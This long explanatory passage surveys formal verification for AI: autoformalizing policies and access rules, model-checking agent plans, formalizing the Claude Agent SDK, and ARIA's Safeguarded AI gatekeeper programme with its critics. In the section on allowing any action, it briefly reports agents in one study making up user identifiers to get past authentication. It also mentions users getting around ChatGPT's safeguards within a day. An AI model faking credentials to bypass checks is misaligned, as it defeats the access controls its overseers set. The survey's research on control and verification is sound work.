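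Checking whether translations of the answer agree would not help in Dana's case. If the language model chose rule A when it formalized the handbook, the variable is `monthsEmployed`, so all three translations will correctly set it to 18 and the service will approve the answer. The model formalized the handbook only once, and doing so removed the ambiguity. If it had used a vaguer variable such as `monthsOfService`, one language model might have entered 18 and another 8, and the disagreement would have revealed the problem.

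Repeating the first translation helps only if the results differ. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a language model formalize sections of Texas law, translate the result back into English, and formalize that English. A formal tool then tests whether the two formalizations are equivalent, which can reveal a condition that one of the steps dropped. But if the first step chose rule A, the English version will probably mention 12 months of employment, and the second formalization will match the first.

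### Finding the cases a text leaves open

When translations of a rule differ, choosing the most common one is risky. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) examined this risk for AWS security rules. In one of its examples, a language model might take "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated" to require any valid credentials, certificates on both sides of the connection, or certificates plus a signed token that authorizes payments. Experts judged 20 cases and found the most common translation unsafe in 25% of them.

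Their alternative is to sort the candidates from strict to lenient and look for two limits. Anything that meets the stricter limit certainly satisfies the rule, and anything that fails the more lenient one certainly violates it.

Dana's handbook shows how this works. Rule B is stricter than rule A, because anyone with 12 full-time months also has 12 months of employment. If these are the only two readings, an employee who meets B qualifies either way, and one who fails A doesn't qualify either way. The remaining employees are those who

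- work full-time now,
- have been employed for at least 12 months, and
- have worked full-time for fewer than 12 of them.

Acar and Goldweber call a formula for such undecided cases the ambiguity residue. Here it describes Dana's situation exactly and gives the company a precise question to answer. A 3/3 agreement score only indicates the service's confidence in a translation.

To find the two limits, a language model has to judge whether the difference between neighbouring candidates matters for the original sentence. Acar and Goldweber prove that the method is safe if the language model never wrongly accepts a step from one candidate to the next, and they checked the proof in Lean. Whether the language model meets that condition has to be tested. The method was safe in all 20 cases that experts judged, but Acar and Goldweber found three unsafe results among 152 further statements. They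 inspected only the cases that another language model had flagged, so there may be more.

People often notice an ambiguity most easily in a concrete case. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) measures a policy's ambiguity by how much raters disagree about whether particular actions comply with it. Dana's job history would be a good test case, since two careful readers of the handbook could reach opposite answers.

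An and colleagues found similar gaps in Ryanair's policy. Passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes those who took the delayed flight. Revising the formalized policy took several hours of human work. On 62 test cases, the revision raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to zero. The drop to zero is weak evidence that the revised policy prevents wrong approvals, because only 18 of the cases had wrong answers and about two thirds of all the tests were available during the revision.

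### Access rules and the "Verifiable Synthesis Paradox"

Access rules determine who can read, change or delete data. The rules a cloud service enforces are already formal, but administrators usually start with a sentence in English. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes a "Verifiable Synthesis Paradox" in translating such sentences. If an administrator can give a complete and unambiguous specification, existing tools can compile it and no language model is needed. If the specification is ambiguous, there is no correct answer to check the language model's interpretation against.

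One study tested language models on 587 AWS policies. Each model explained a policy in English, then wrote a new policy from that explanation alone, and a program checked whether the two policies permitted the same requests. They did for 15% to 46% of the policies with non-reasoning models, and for 86% to 94% with most reasoning models. Claude was an exception among the reasoning models at 36%, even though its explanations were consistent. When the reasoning models had to predict whether a policy would allow particular requests, they were right 59% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

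These results show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a correct policy, but they don't establish the paradox. A reconstruction may fail because the explanation left something out, which also happens when people write specifications. The paradox also leaves out a middle case, in which an administrator starts with an ambiguous sentence and settles its meaning by answering questions about it.

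The researchers' own tool, PolicySummarizer, translates in the opposite direction, starting from the finished policy and computing an exact pattern for all the resources the policy makes accessible. Such patterns can be unreadable, and one had more than 4,000 characters, so a language model writes a simpler one. The tool then counts the strings, up to a fixed length, that match both patterns and divides by the number that match at least one, which gives a similarity between 0 and 1. If the similarity is below a threshold the user sets, the tool shows the exact pattern instead.

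Similarity averaged 0.93 across 746 policies from three cloud providers. A policy with a high score can still contain a serious error, because a folder of medical records may account for very few of the matching strings. The researchers recommend a threshold of 1 for high-stakes reviews.

In a user study, 41 graduate students and software engineers reviewed policies first as raw text and then with PolicySummarizer:

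| Task | Correct with raw text | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy makes accessible | 61% | 100% |
| Name an accessible path outside the intended storage | 71% | 85% |
| List access added by a revision | 44% | 95% |
| List access removed by a revision | 39% | 93% |

In the last two tasks, the revised policy looked different but permitted exactly the same things, so the right answer to both was "none". When reading the raw text, most participants saw changes that didn't exist.

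Everyone saw the raw text first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The researchers estimate that practice alone would have raised the score on the hardest task to about 70%, well below 93%. They also acknowledge that a simple equivalence check would have solved that task. The study shows that people understand a policy much better from an accurate summary, but the researchers didn't test whether people notice when a clearly summarized policy is not what their organization wanted.

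*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) addresses the middle case by settling the meaning of the text before writing a policy in Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. In its example, a musician shares an album with her band and writes that "the producer may also download any track". This could give the producer access in addition to the band, or it could restrict access to a band member who is also the producer. The system turns each sentence into a small formal condition and shows it to a reviewer for approval. If the text doesn't make clear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the system also prompts the reviewer to decide, which addresses the "and to nobody else" problem from Dana's handbook.

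The system uses the approved conditions to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny. A language model then writes the policy, and a solver checks it against those limits. On 200 test cases, 89% of the policies permitted exactly the same requests as the reference policy, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the review, and the reviewer can be another language model. In the album example, a language model approved the condition `principal.isProducer`, which lets any user marked as a producer download the tracks, including producers who never worked on the album. The finished policy passed all seven checks, and the solver had no way to detect the problem. The researchers later use this example to show how a reviewer can correct a condition.

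### Conditions that a language model decides

Some rules depend on judgements that are hard to reduce to variables. A customer-service policy may require a chatbot to bring in a human agent once a customer has raised the same unresolved request three times. To count the repeats, a program first has to determine whether differently worded messages make the same request.

Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, leave such questions to a language model. Their system turns a policy into a Python program that combines exact calculations with predicates, here meaning questions that a small language model answers with a label such as "yes" or "no". For the customer-service rule, the program asks two questions:

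- Did the customer raise the same unresolved request at least three times?
- Did the chatbot's last reply connect the customer with a human agent?

The chatbot acted correctly if both answers are "yes" or both are "no".

Claude Opus 4.8 writes the program and searches for conversations where the program departs from the policy. Another instance of Opus, acting as a teacher, labels these conversations. Each one enters the training set only if the teacher's label matches the label intended by the instance that wrote it. As with redundant translations, this filters out random errors but not a misreading that both instances share.

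On four tasks, the programs raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model, from 38–60% to 78–87%. They also made decisions more stable. The researchers repeated one task five times and counted the decisions that changed at least once. When GPT-5.5 applied the policy directly, 37% of its decisions changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure was 26%. When two open-weight models ran the program instead, only 5–7% changed.

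Stable decisions can still be wrong. In one conversation, a customer asks for a refund for a blender that never arrived, then learns that someone signed for it and asks twice more. Under the policy, a message doesn't count as a repetition if it contains new information that "changes the situation". The signature turns a lost parcel into a disputed delivery, so the second message doesn't count, and the chatbot was right not to bring in a human. An early version of the program narrowed the exception to information that changes what the customer fundamentally needs, so it counted all three messages and marked the chatbot's behaviour as wrong. The search for counterexamples exposed this error, but a similar one could remain in a finished program.

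Nothing then verifies that each predicate means the same as the clause it replaces, or that the language model answers it correctly in a given case. A solver could treat the answers as unknown inputs and prove that the Python code combines them as intended, but it could not prove that a customer really made the same request three times. Amazon's service also relies on language models for the facts of a case, but a solver derives the verdict from rules that people can inspect in advance. Mazza and Levi write that their programs' correctness depends on the teacher's reading of the policy, and that verifying such programs remains an open problem.

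*VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025) used Amazon's method to translate accounting and securities rules into logic, but no solver checked answers against those rules. Instead, it put the formulas and their English versions into a language model's prompt as guidance. Accuracy on financial questions rose by 4.3 percentage points to 94.7%.

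## Formal models of AI agents and their plans

Researchers have also begun to model the AI agents that act in these environments. An agent combines a language model with ordinary software that passes the language model's requests to tools, such as a program that copies or deletes files. A formal model can describe the plan the agent has written, the software that carries it out, or how the language model chooses its next action.

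Suppose an agent has to move a customer database to an archive. It plans to copy the database and then delete the original. The company forbids the agent from deleting the original unless the archive holds a copy.

### Plans as Kripke structures

Newcomb and Ochoa's review includes *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), in which language models turn plans written in English into Kripke structures. A Kripke structure is a transition system in which each state is labelled with the facts that are true there. The language model also writes the goal as a formula, and the model checker NuSMV tests whether the structure satisfies it.

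The translation has four parts:

- Each fact becomes a variable that is true or false, such as `copied`.
- The description of the starting situation sets the initial values.
- Each action becomes a conditional update, which changes the facts if the action's preconditions hold.
- A variable called `stage` steps through the plan, so the actions happen in order.

The copying step of the archive plan could look like this:

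```
next(copied) := case
  stage = s0 & archiveOnline : TRUE;
  TRUE                       : copied;
esac;
```

If the archive is online at stage `s0`, `copied` becomes true; otherwise it keeps its old value. The goal is `F(copied & deleted)`, where F means "eventually". NuSMV searches for a run of limited length that violates the goal.

A formal model of this kind has only one run, because `stage` fixes the order of the actions and each action has a single outcome. Checking the model amounts to replaying the plan, much as VAL does for PDDL. The check doesn't cover what happens if the archive fills up halfway through the copy, unless someone adds that outcome to the model.

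The goal formula is also weak. If a third step emptied the archive, `F(copied & deleted)` would still hold, because `copied & deleted` was true after the second step. Requiring the goal to be true at the final stage would catch this.

Ramani and colleagues tested the method on a simplified version of PlanBench, a planning benchmark, where the task was to classify plans as valid or invalid. They also had the same language models judge the plans directly.

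| Language model | Method | No verdict | Accuracy | Approved plans that were valid | Valid plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 99.44% | 93.34% |
| GPT-5 | Direct judgement | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% | 99.65% |
| GPT-4o | NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 59.19% | 45.54% |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgement | 0% | 80.37% | 97.00% | 67.99% |

The accuracy figures leave out plans that received no verdict, which happened mostly because the generated file contained errors. If these plans count as failures, the NuSMV method was right on 89% of plans with GPT-5 and 34% with GPT-4o. Most of GPT-5's wrong verdicts rejected valid plans, which is usually less harmful than accepting invalid ones.

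Both language models did better without the model checker, and GPT-5 also took a third of the time. NuSMV doesn't make reasoning mistakes, but the language model can make new ones in the translation. Ramani and colleagues argue that direct judgements lack formal guarantees, but NuSMV's guarantee covers only the generated formal model, and some of GPT-5's formal models passed without fully reflecting the plan. A wrong formal model can also produce the right verdict by chance, since there are only two possible answers. Dantas and colleagues note that the study doesn't establish whether the formal models were correct.

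### Predicting the model checker's verdict

A model checker needs a formal version of each rule, but many rules exist only in English. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) trained a system to estimate whether a language model's verdict on a plan would match a model checker's.

Each training example contains a plan, a rule in English and the same rule in logic. A program with a fixed grammar turns the plan into an automaton, and a model checker determines whether the automaton satisfies the logical rule in a given model of the world. Separately, a language model takes the plan and the English rule and outputs a verdict on whether the plan satisfies the rule, with an explanation. A small neural network learns to map each plan and explanation to a point, so that a flat boundary separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

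For a new plan and a new English rule, RepV uses only the location of the new point and doesn't run a model checker. If the point is on the "safe" side, the language model's verdict is probably correct, but the plan may still be dangerous. For example, a plan to drive through a red light counts as "safe" if the language model correctly labels it a violation.

RepV also estimates the probability that the verdict is correct. It measures the point's distance from the centre of the nearest cluster and compares it with the distances in earlier cases for which the model checker's verdict is known. Yang and colleagues call the result a "probabilistic guarantee". An estimate of 95% means that about 5 in 100 similar verdicts will be wrong, without identifying which ones. A proof, by contrast, would rule out a violation in this plan if the formal rule and the model of the world are correct.

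The estimate also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Figures calibrated on driving plans may not hold for a warehouse robot. The researchers used the estimates to train the AI system that writes the plans, which raised its compliance rate by up to 15%. This training changes the plans the system writes, so the estimates need recalibrating afterwards.

RepV was more than 90% accurate in simulated driving, outdoor driving, indoor navigation and flight, up to 15% better than the methods the researchers compared it with. The model checker supplied the answers used for both training and scoring, so any mistake in the logical rules would affect both.

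### Formalizing the Claude Agent SDK

Even a correct plan may not be carried out as written. A tool can fail, or the software that runs the plan can start two steps at once and finish them in the wrong order. If it sent the copy and delete requests together to save time, it might delete the database before the copy was complete. This software is ordinary code, so developers can use formal models to search it for bugs, as Specula does with databases.

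In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, described formalizing the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. Tolmach and Klaus recount that he had Claude Opus 5.5 do this in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that fixed bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the order of concurrent steps).

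Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, a third-party package for coding agents, shows how such a run can work, but it doesn't show how Cherny's run worked. The agent uses TLA+ for shutdown and the order of events in threads, and Lean for arithmetic and step-by-step changes of state. It tests each property against deliberate mistakes, some taken from past bug fixes. It then traces every counterexample to lines of source code, checks whether the program's normal settings allow it, and tries to reproduce it.

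Tolmach and Klaus call the result good news but don't accept an automated run as evidence that the code is correct. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification and so benefits if companies believe automated runs aren't enough.

Because Claude writes its own interpretation of the code, it might leave out an error path or wrongly assume that a function is never called again before its first call finishes, and the proofs would still succeed. Proofs about the compiled code itself, such as Anthropic's, avoid this problem.

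The other problem is that the proved statement may not be what the developers wanted. For a queue that several threads share, someone has to decide whether to prove that items leave in order, that no thread can block the others, or some other property. They also have to decide which operations count as a single step and whether the program can run out of memory.

Tolmach and Klaus give an example of a bad formal statement from the benchmark FaithformBench. Researchers gave Kimina, a language model trained to write formal statements, the false claim "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and an impossible assumption makes the false claim provable. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled but only 60.5% matched the original mathematics.

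They recommend translating code with a program that follows fixed rules. Correcting one rule then fixes every translation that uses it, whereas a language model can make a different mistake each time. An easier check is to run the formal model and the real program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. For an abstract formal model of a concurrent design, they want an argument that the model covers all the code's relevant behavior. Their commercial interest doesn't weaken these points, which are consistent with the errors the SysMoBench team found in ZooKeeper's formal model.

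A language model can also document how a program corresponds to a formal model. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a study by Jha and colleagues in which a language model writes a C program, a formal model and a map between their parts. A person can inspect the map, but the language model may have made the same mistake in all three.

Some agent software lays out its steps in advance as a graph, which makes them much easier to check. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, which extracts such graphs from four common frameworks. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a policy on human approval. Checking took less than a second for graphs with up to 5,000 nodes. But AgentProof can't check plans that agents make while running, as most agents do.

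### Allowing any action at every step

The most cautious formal model of a language model allows it to request any available action at any time. Suppose the software refuses to delete the original until a copy has succeeded. Only three states are then reachable: the agent has done neither, has only made the copy, or has done both. The company's rule holds for any language model in this software, including one that tries to break it, so replacing the language model doesn't invalidate the proof.

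Dantas and colleagues describe AgentVerify, a system that models the language model in this way. Its properties cover the agent's memory, its use of tools and when a person has to be involved. Dantas and colleagues rate the AgentVerify study as having a high risk of bias.

Few useful properties hold under this assumption. For example, "the agent eventually archives the database" doesn't hold, because the language model may do nothing forever. A fairness assumption ruled out such endless runs for the spinlock, but here it would assume that the language model eventually makes the right request, which is what needs to be proved. The formal model also can't be used to show that the language model will choose the right database to copy.

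Even the safety result depends on a complete list of the actions the agent can take. If the agent can also type commands into a terminal, it may be able to delete the database without using the tool that enforces the rule. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, software blocked up to 94% of agents' unsafe actions in customer-service tasks, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents made up user identifiers to get past authentication.

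### Assigning probabilities to actions

A Markov chain gives each step a probability, so it can show how likely the agent is to finish. Suppose recorded runs give the following probabilities for the agent's next step when it hasn't yet copied the database:

| Next step | Original language model | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the database | 60% | 45% |
| Tries to delete it and is refused | 10% | 10% |
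| Does nothing | 25% | 25% |
| Gives up | 5% | 20% |

Refused requests and idle steps leave the agent in the same state. The probability p that it eventually makes a copy therefore satisfies p = 0.60 + 0.35p, which gives p = 0.60 / 0.65, or 92%. After the update, the probability is 0.45 / 0.65, or 69%. The first result was correct for the old language model but is weak evidence about the new one.

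Small samples add uncertainty. If the 5% comes from 200 recorded steps, the true rate of giving up could plausibly be from 2% to 8%, which puts p between about 97% and 88%. The chain also assumes that the next step depends only on the current state. A real language model's output depends on the conversation so far, and the model may be more likely to give up after several refusals.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) avoids both problems by taking the probabilities directly from the language model. Each state of its Markov chain is the complete text so far, and each step adds one token (a word or part of a word). PCTL is a logic for properties such as "the probability of eventually reaching a biased text is below 1%", and the model checker Storm computes the probabilities in these properties.

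A language model can choose from thousands of tokens at every step, so the formal model includes only the most likely ones, adding them until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches a limit k. The remaining probability goes to an end state that stands for all other continuations. A scoring program then assigns each text a number that indicates, for example, whether it contains male or female terms.

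One experiment used the opening "The player won because", with α set to 0.8 and k to 15, and followed the text for five tokens. Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, produced a chain of about 260,000 states. Building the chain took over six hours, and checking each property took about seven more hours. The probability of male terms was 3.65%, compared with 0.30% for female terms.

These figures are lower bounds because each step can send a fifth of the probability to the end state, or more if the limit k applies first. After five tokens, the chain may cover only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the probability of what the language model could write. A score of zero can also be uninformative. BERT and Gemma-7B scored zero for both male and female terms, but Gross and colleagues report that neither produced useful output for this opening.

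The results also apply to only one prompt. Replacing "player" with a near-synonym like "athlete" or "contestant" considerably changed the probability of male terms. An agent's prompt changes with every tool result, and a single action can take hundreds of tokens, so this method is far from covering an agent's behaviour.

ProbGuard estimates a Markov chain from an agent's recorded runs. Dantas and colleagues report that it warned of violations in autonomous driving up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. AgentGuard updates its probabilities while the agent runs, so it can adapt when the agent's behaviour changes, but only after observing the change.

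Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, only ProbGuard relies on a probabilistic formal model. The reviewed systems verify plans of 5 to 30 actions, while long software tasks may need hundreds. The reviewers give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest grade for certainty, which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. The review is also incomplete, because when the team repeated its search in September 2026, it found 11 more studies that all three reviewers considered eligible, ten of them published before the original search.

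## World models for open domains: the Safeguarded AI programme

For an agent that can only copy and delete a database, a formal model needs just a handful of states. An AI system that runs a power grid or gives medical advice affects machines, bodies and people, so a formal model of its possible effects has to cover some of these too. AI researchers call such a description a world model.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that safety-critical AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee based on a world model. They consider testing insufficient, noting that OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before releasing it and users still got around its safeguards within a day.

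### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system, in their definition, has three components besides the AI itself:

- The world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the outside world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier calculates how well the system satisfies the specification in the world model.

The verifier's result can be a proof that no violation is possible, an upper bound on the probability of one, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation. The definition also includes two requirements that the verifier can't check: the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, and the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, over-approximating where feasible.

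Suppose an AI system decides how many generators to run on a small grid. Each generator supplies 50 megawatts and fails on 2% of evenings, independently of the others. Evening demand is 100 megawatts, or 110 when a new factory runs its furnace, and nobody knows how often that will be. The specification allows a blackout risk of at most 1% per evening, whatever the factory does.

| Generators running | Blackout risk, furnace off | Blackout risk, furnace on |
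|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.23% |

With three generators and the furnace on, a single failure causes a blackout, so the risk is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. The verifier rejects that plan. It accepts a plan with four generators, because the risk is below 1% whether the furnace is on or off.

The example contains two kinds of uncertainty. The chance of a generator failing is Bayesian uncertainty, because people can estimate it from records and revise the estimate as more come in. The furnace involves Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight. People have no basis for giving it a probability, so the world model only lists the possibilities. Together the two kinds produce imprecise probabilities, so the blackout risk with three generators is a range, from 0.12% to 5.9%.

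If the modeller had guessed that the furnace runs on one evening in ten, the average risk with three generators would have been 0.69%, and the plan would have passed. If the furnace then ran every evening, the real risk would be 5.9%.

Dalrymple and colleagues write a world model as a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set (P) of probability distributions (Δ) over the next observation and state. In the grid example, for the action "run three generators", the model returns one distribution with the furnace off and another with it on. The guarantee must hold for every distribution in the set.

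The world model can leave out most of the world. The grid's model doesn't need to describe what the factory makes, because that affects blackouts only through the demand for power. It does need to include storms if a storm can stop two generators at once, since the 0.23% is based on independent failures. A model that over-approximates too much, for example one in which the factory might draw any amount of power, would be safe to rely on, but no plan would pass.

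The same trade-off applies to people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check them all. This works if the AI system can stay safe whatever people do. But if the set includes a pedestrian stepping out one metre in front of a moving car, no driving system can pass verification. Somebody then has to narrow the set, and the guarantee holds only while people stay within it.

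### Six levels of world model

The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models that scientists have proposed |
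| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, possibly written by AI, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Dalrymple and colleagues place programs written by language models at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. They expect accuracy to be one of the main difficulties. A full audit is also a lot of work. People took several hours to correct one airline's formalized refund policy, and a national grid is much more complicated.

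Level 4 requires a sound abstraction, which is an over-approximation of the laws of physics that comes with a proof. Some ordinary software comes close to level 5, even though that level sounds more ambitious. For example, a login program that rejects every wrong password needs no model of its users, only hardware that runs it correctly. One system can also mix levels, with a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

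### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple took the proposal to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backed it with £59 million. The programme's first thesis, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only within agreed limits. Building one takes three steps:

1. AI systems and experts in the domain write a world model and a specification together, and people audit both.
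2. Developers adapt a powerful AI model into a controller for the task that is easier to verify.
3. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and a small verified program checks the proof.

If verification of the main controller fails, a backup controller with stronger guarantees takes over. On the small grid, the gatekeeper would block the plan to run three generators.

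In the thesis, Dalrymple proposed to demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing clinical trials. Dalrymple also had a political aim, and thought the main players would have reason to agree to the approach if it could make superhuman AI safe to use within 15 years and earn more than 5% of what unconstrained AI would earn in the meantime.

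His criteria for early applications were cautious. Scientists should already broadly understand the domain and be able to measure it in enough detail, and small differences in its starting conditions shouldn't make it unpredictable. He preferred domains that were difficult simply because they had many moving parts.

### The change of course

In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, an £18 million award to a single organisation. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities he wanted to fund would soon exist anyway. The AI-written formal models and proofs of Raft libraries show that he was largely right about software. There is less evidence about physical systems, and even the best language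 model fell far short of the reference systems on the Simulink tasks.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, she moves the £18 million into tools for writing and checking formal models. She also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. A gatekeeper constrains only the AI systems whose operators choose to use one, and according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available.

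The first applications are now in cybersecurity. ARIA dropped its planned second call for physical applications and is spending £22 million on eight projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified components in real systems, including a helicopter with people on board, withstood sustained attacks by testers. In its call for proposals, ARIA (2026) promises proof that a system's behaviour stays within its specification.

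This brings the programme back towards more closed domains, where a formal model can be compared with code. The programme still lists power grids and supply chains for later work, but it is due to finish at the end of 2027.

### What the teams have produced

University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports nine teams in the Safeguarded AI programme's original applications area. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, gives the budget for infrastructure and interfaces.

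| Part | Size | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 22 projects | 15 active, 7 closed |
| Infrastructure and interfaces | £14.2m for 3 to 6 teams | Under way |
| Social questions | 6 teams | Under way |
| Machine learning | £18m | Cancelled |
| Original applications | 9 teams | No second phase |
| Cybersecurity | £22m | 8 projects |

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of theory projects, the 22 projects should together produce one dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages. In May 2026 Ammann still described this as a goal. Her reading list includes a 2026 paper by two of the project leaders, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, on combining Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a system is stable.

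The programme page describes one applications team in detail. SAILS, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains. It then built a library and mathematical models of the processes, identified promising uses and began working with industrial partners. This is useful preparation, but ARIA does not report a proved limit on drug shortages or a measured saving. The programme has not yet shown that its approach works for a physical system in use.

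### A language for combining models

A realistic model of a grid needs several kinds of mathematics. A Markov chain suits generator failures, and voltages need differential equations. The grid model may also need an epidemic model, since a lockdown changes the demand for power. Ammann therefore doesn't want to choose one modelling language. The theory teams are designing a common framework in which experts and AI agents can define specialised languages and connect them. It is based on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together.

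The framework should handle finite and continuous systems, random and non-random ones, and both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. It requires only that a state space be σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover it. The number line qualifies because the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on together cover it. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the basis of SQL databases.

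The toolkit also needs certificates, which are evidence that a simple program can check. A supermartingale, one of the kinds on Ammann's list, is roughly a danger score for each state. The score is never negative and is at least 1 in every bad state. From any state that isn't bad, the average score after the next step must be no higher than the current score, under every distribution the world model allows.

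If the score starts at 0.01, the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most 1%. This is because the average score can never rise above 0.01, even if each run is stopped at its first bad state. Runs stopped there have a score of at least 1, so the average is at least the probability of reaching a bad state.

Finding the scores can be very hard, so the plan is to let AI systems search for them, sometimes by training a neural network to produce them. Nobody has to trust these systems, because the checker would reject a wrong certificate.

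The world model has no such checker. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. People will have to examine these carefully, so part of the toolkit is meant to help them find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

### Moving the problem into the world model

Critics see this concentration of trust as the main weakness. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library says that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend that effort directly on working out which threats to worry about.

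Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and outsiders can challenge them. This is an advantage when the assumptions are few and testable. For example, engineers can compare an assumed 2% failure rate with maintenance records. A document with thousands of AI-written assumptions about an economy would be just as explicit, but it isn't clear that anyone could review it well.

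The same speaker objects that the billions of numbers inside an AI model are far too many for verification tools. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper, offers a counterexample in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated method extracted the algorithm that a neural network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it in Python, and proved it correct for all numbers. He calls this a toy example. Guaranteed safe AI doesn't depend on scaling up this method, however, because the verifier can check each proposed action without examining how the AI system arrived at it.

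### Starting conditions

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes the most detailed case against the proposal. Dickson argues, among other things, that even with a perfect theory of physics, we could prove nothing about a particular body or city without data about its present state. Google researchers spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data and still needed correction by hand. Dickson complains that Dalrymple and colleagues deal with this problem in a footnote.

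According to the footnote, people must infer starting conditions from observations and allow conservatively for what they don't know. A defender in the comments under Dickson's post adds that a proof doesn't have to simulate every detail. For example, a weight on a frictionless spring with stiffness k has constant total energy E, so its distance from the middle never exceeds √(2E/k). An upper limit on its energy is therefore enough to limit its movement forever.

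The proof for the car in the earlier section works the same way, since it needs only a maximum speed, a minimum distance and a minimum braking force. The reply therefore holds for machines whose designers can find such a quantity. Another commenter doubts that anything similar exists for complex minds built from neural networks, and nobody in the discussion gives an example for a brain or an immune system.

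### DNA, persuasion and the rest of the internet

Dickson also argues that the most serious threats involve systems nobody can model. He says that to prove a DNA sequence harmless, one would have to simulate several years of its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

One commenter calls Dickson's objection a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesizers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. But their paper also describes an AI system that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a limit. Dickson's objection applies only to the second proposal.

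Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, defends the narrower version in the comments. A public body would sign the sequences it considers safe, and each synthesizer would refuse any sequence without a valid signature and erase its cryptographic keys if someone tampered with it. Proving that a synthesizer never makes an unsigned sequence requires no biology, because this is a property of an engineered device. The biologists who sign a sequence would still have to judge whether it is harmless.

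The proof also has to apply to the actual device. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily tell whether the physical device matches the one in the proof, down to its circuits. Tamper detection helps only if the device was built correctly. Ammann lists this problem among the programme's open challenges.

The effects of persuasion are harder to confine. A chatbot's answer might end up in a speech or an email to a stranger, so Dickson asks whose mind the world model should represent. Listing every possible human reaction doesn't help much, because someone might draw a false conclusion from almost any true sentence. A chatbot that must never mislead anyone would have to say nothing to pass verification.

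Software has a similar problem even though its rules are exact. Another commenter asks how one could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in an old database server elsewhere on the internet. The proof would need a description of every system the program might reach.

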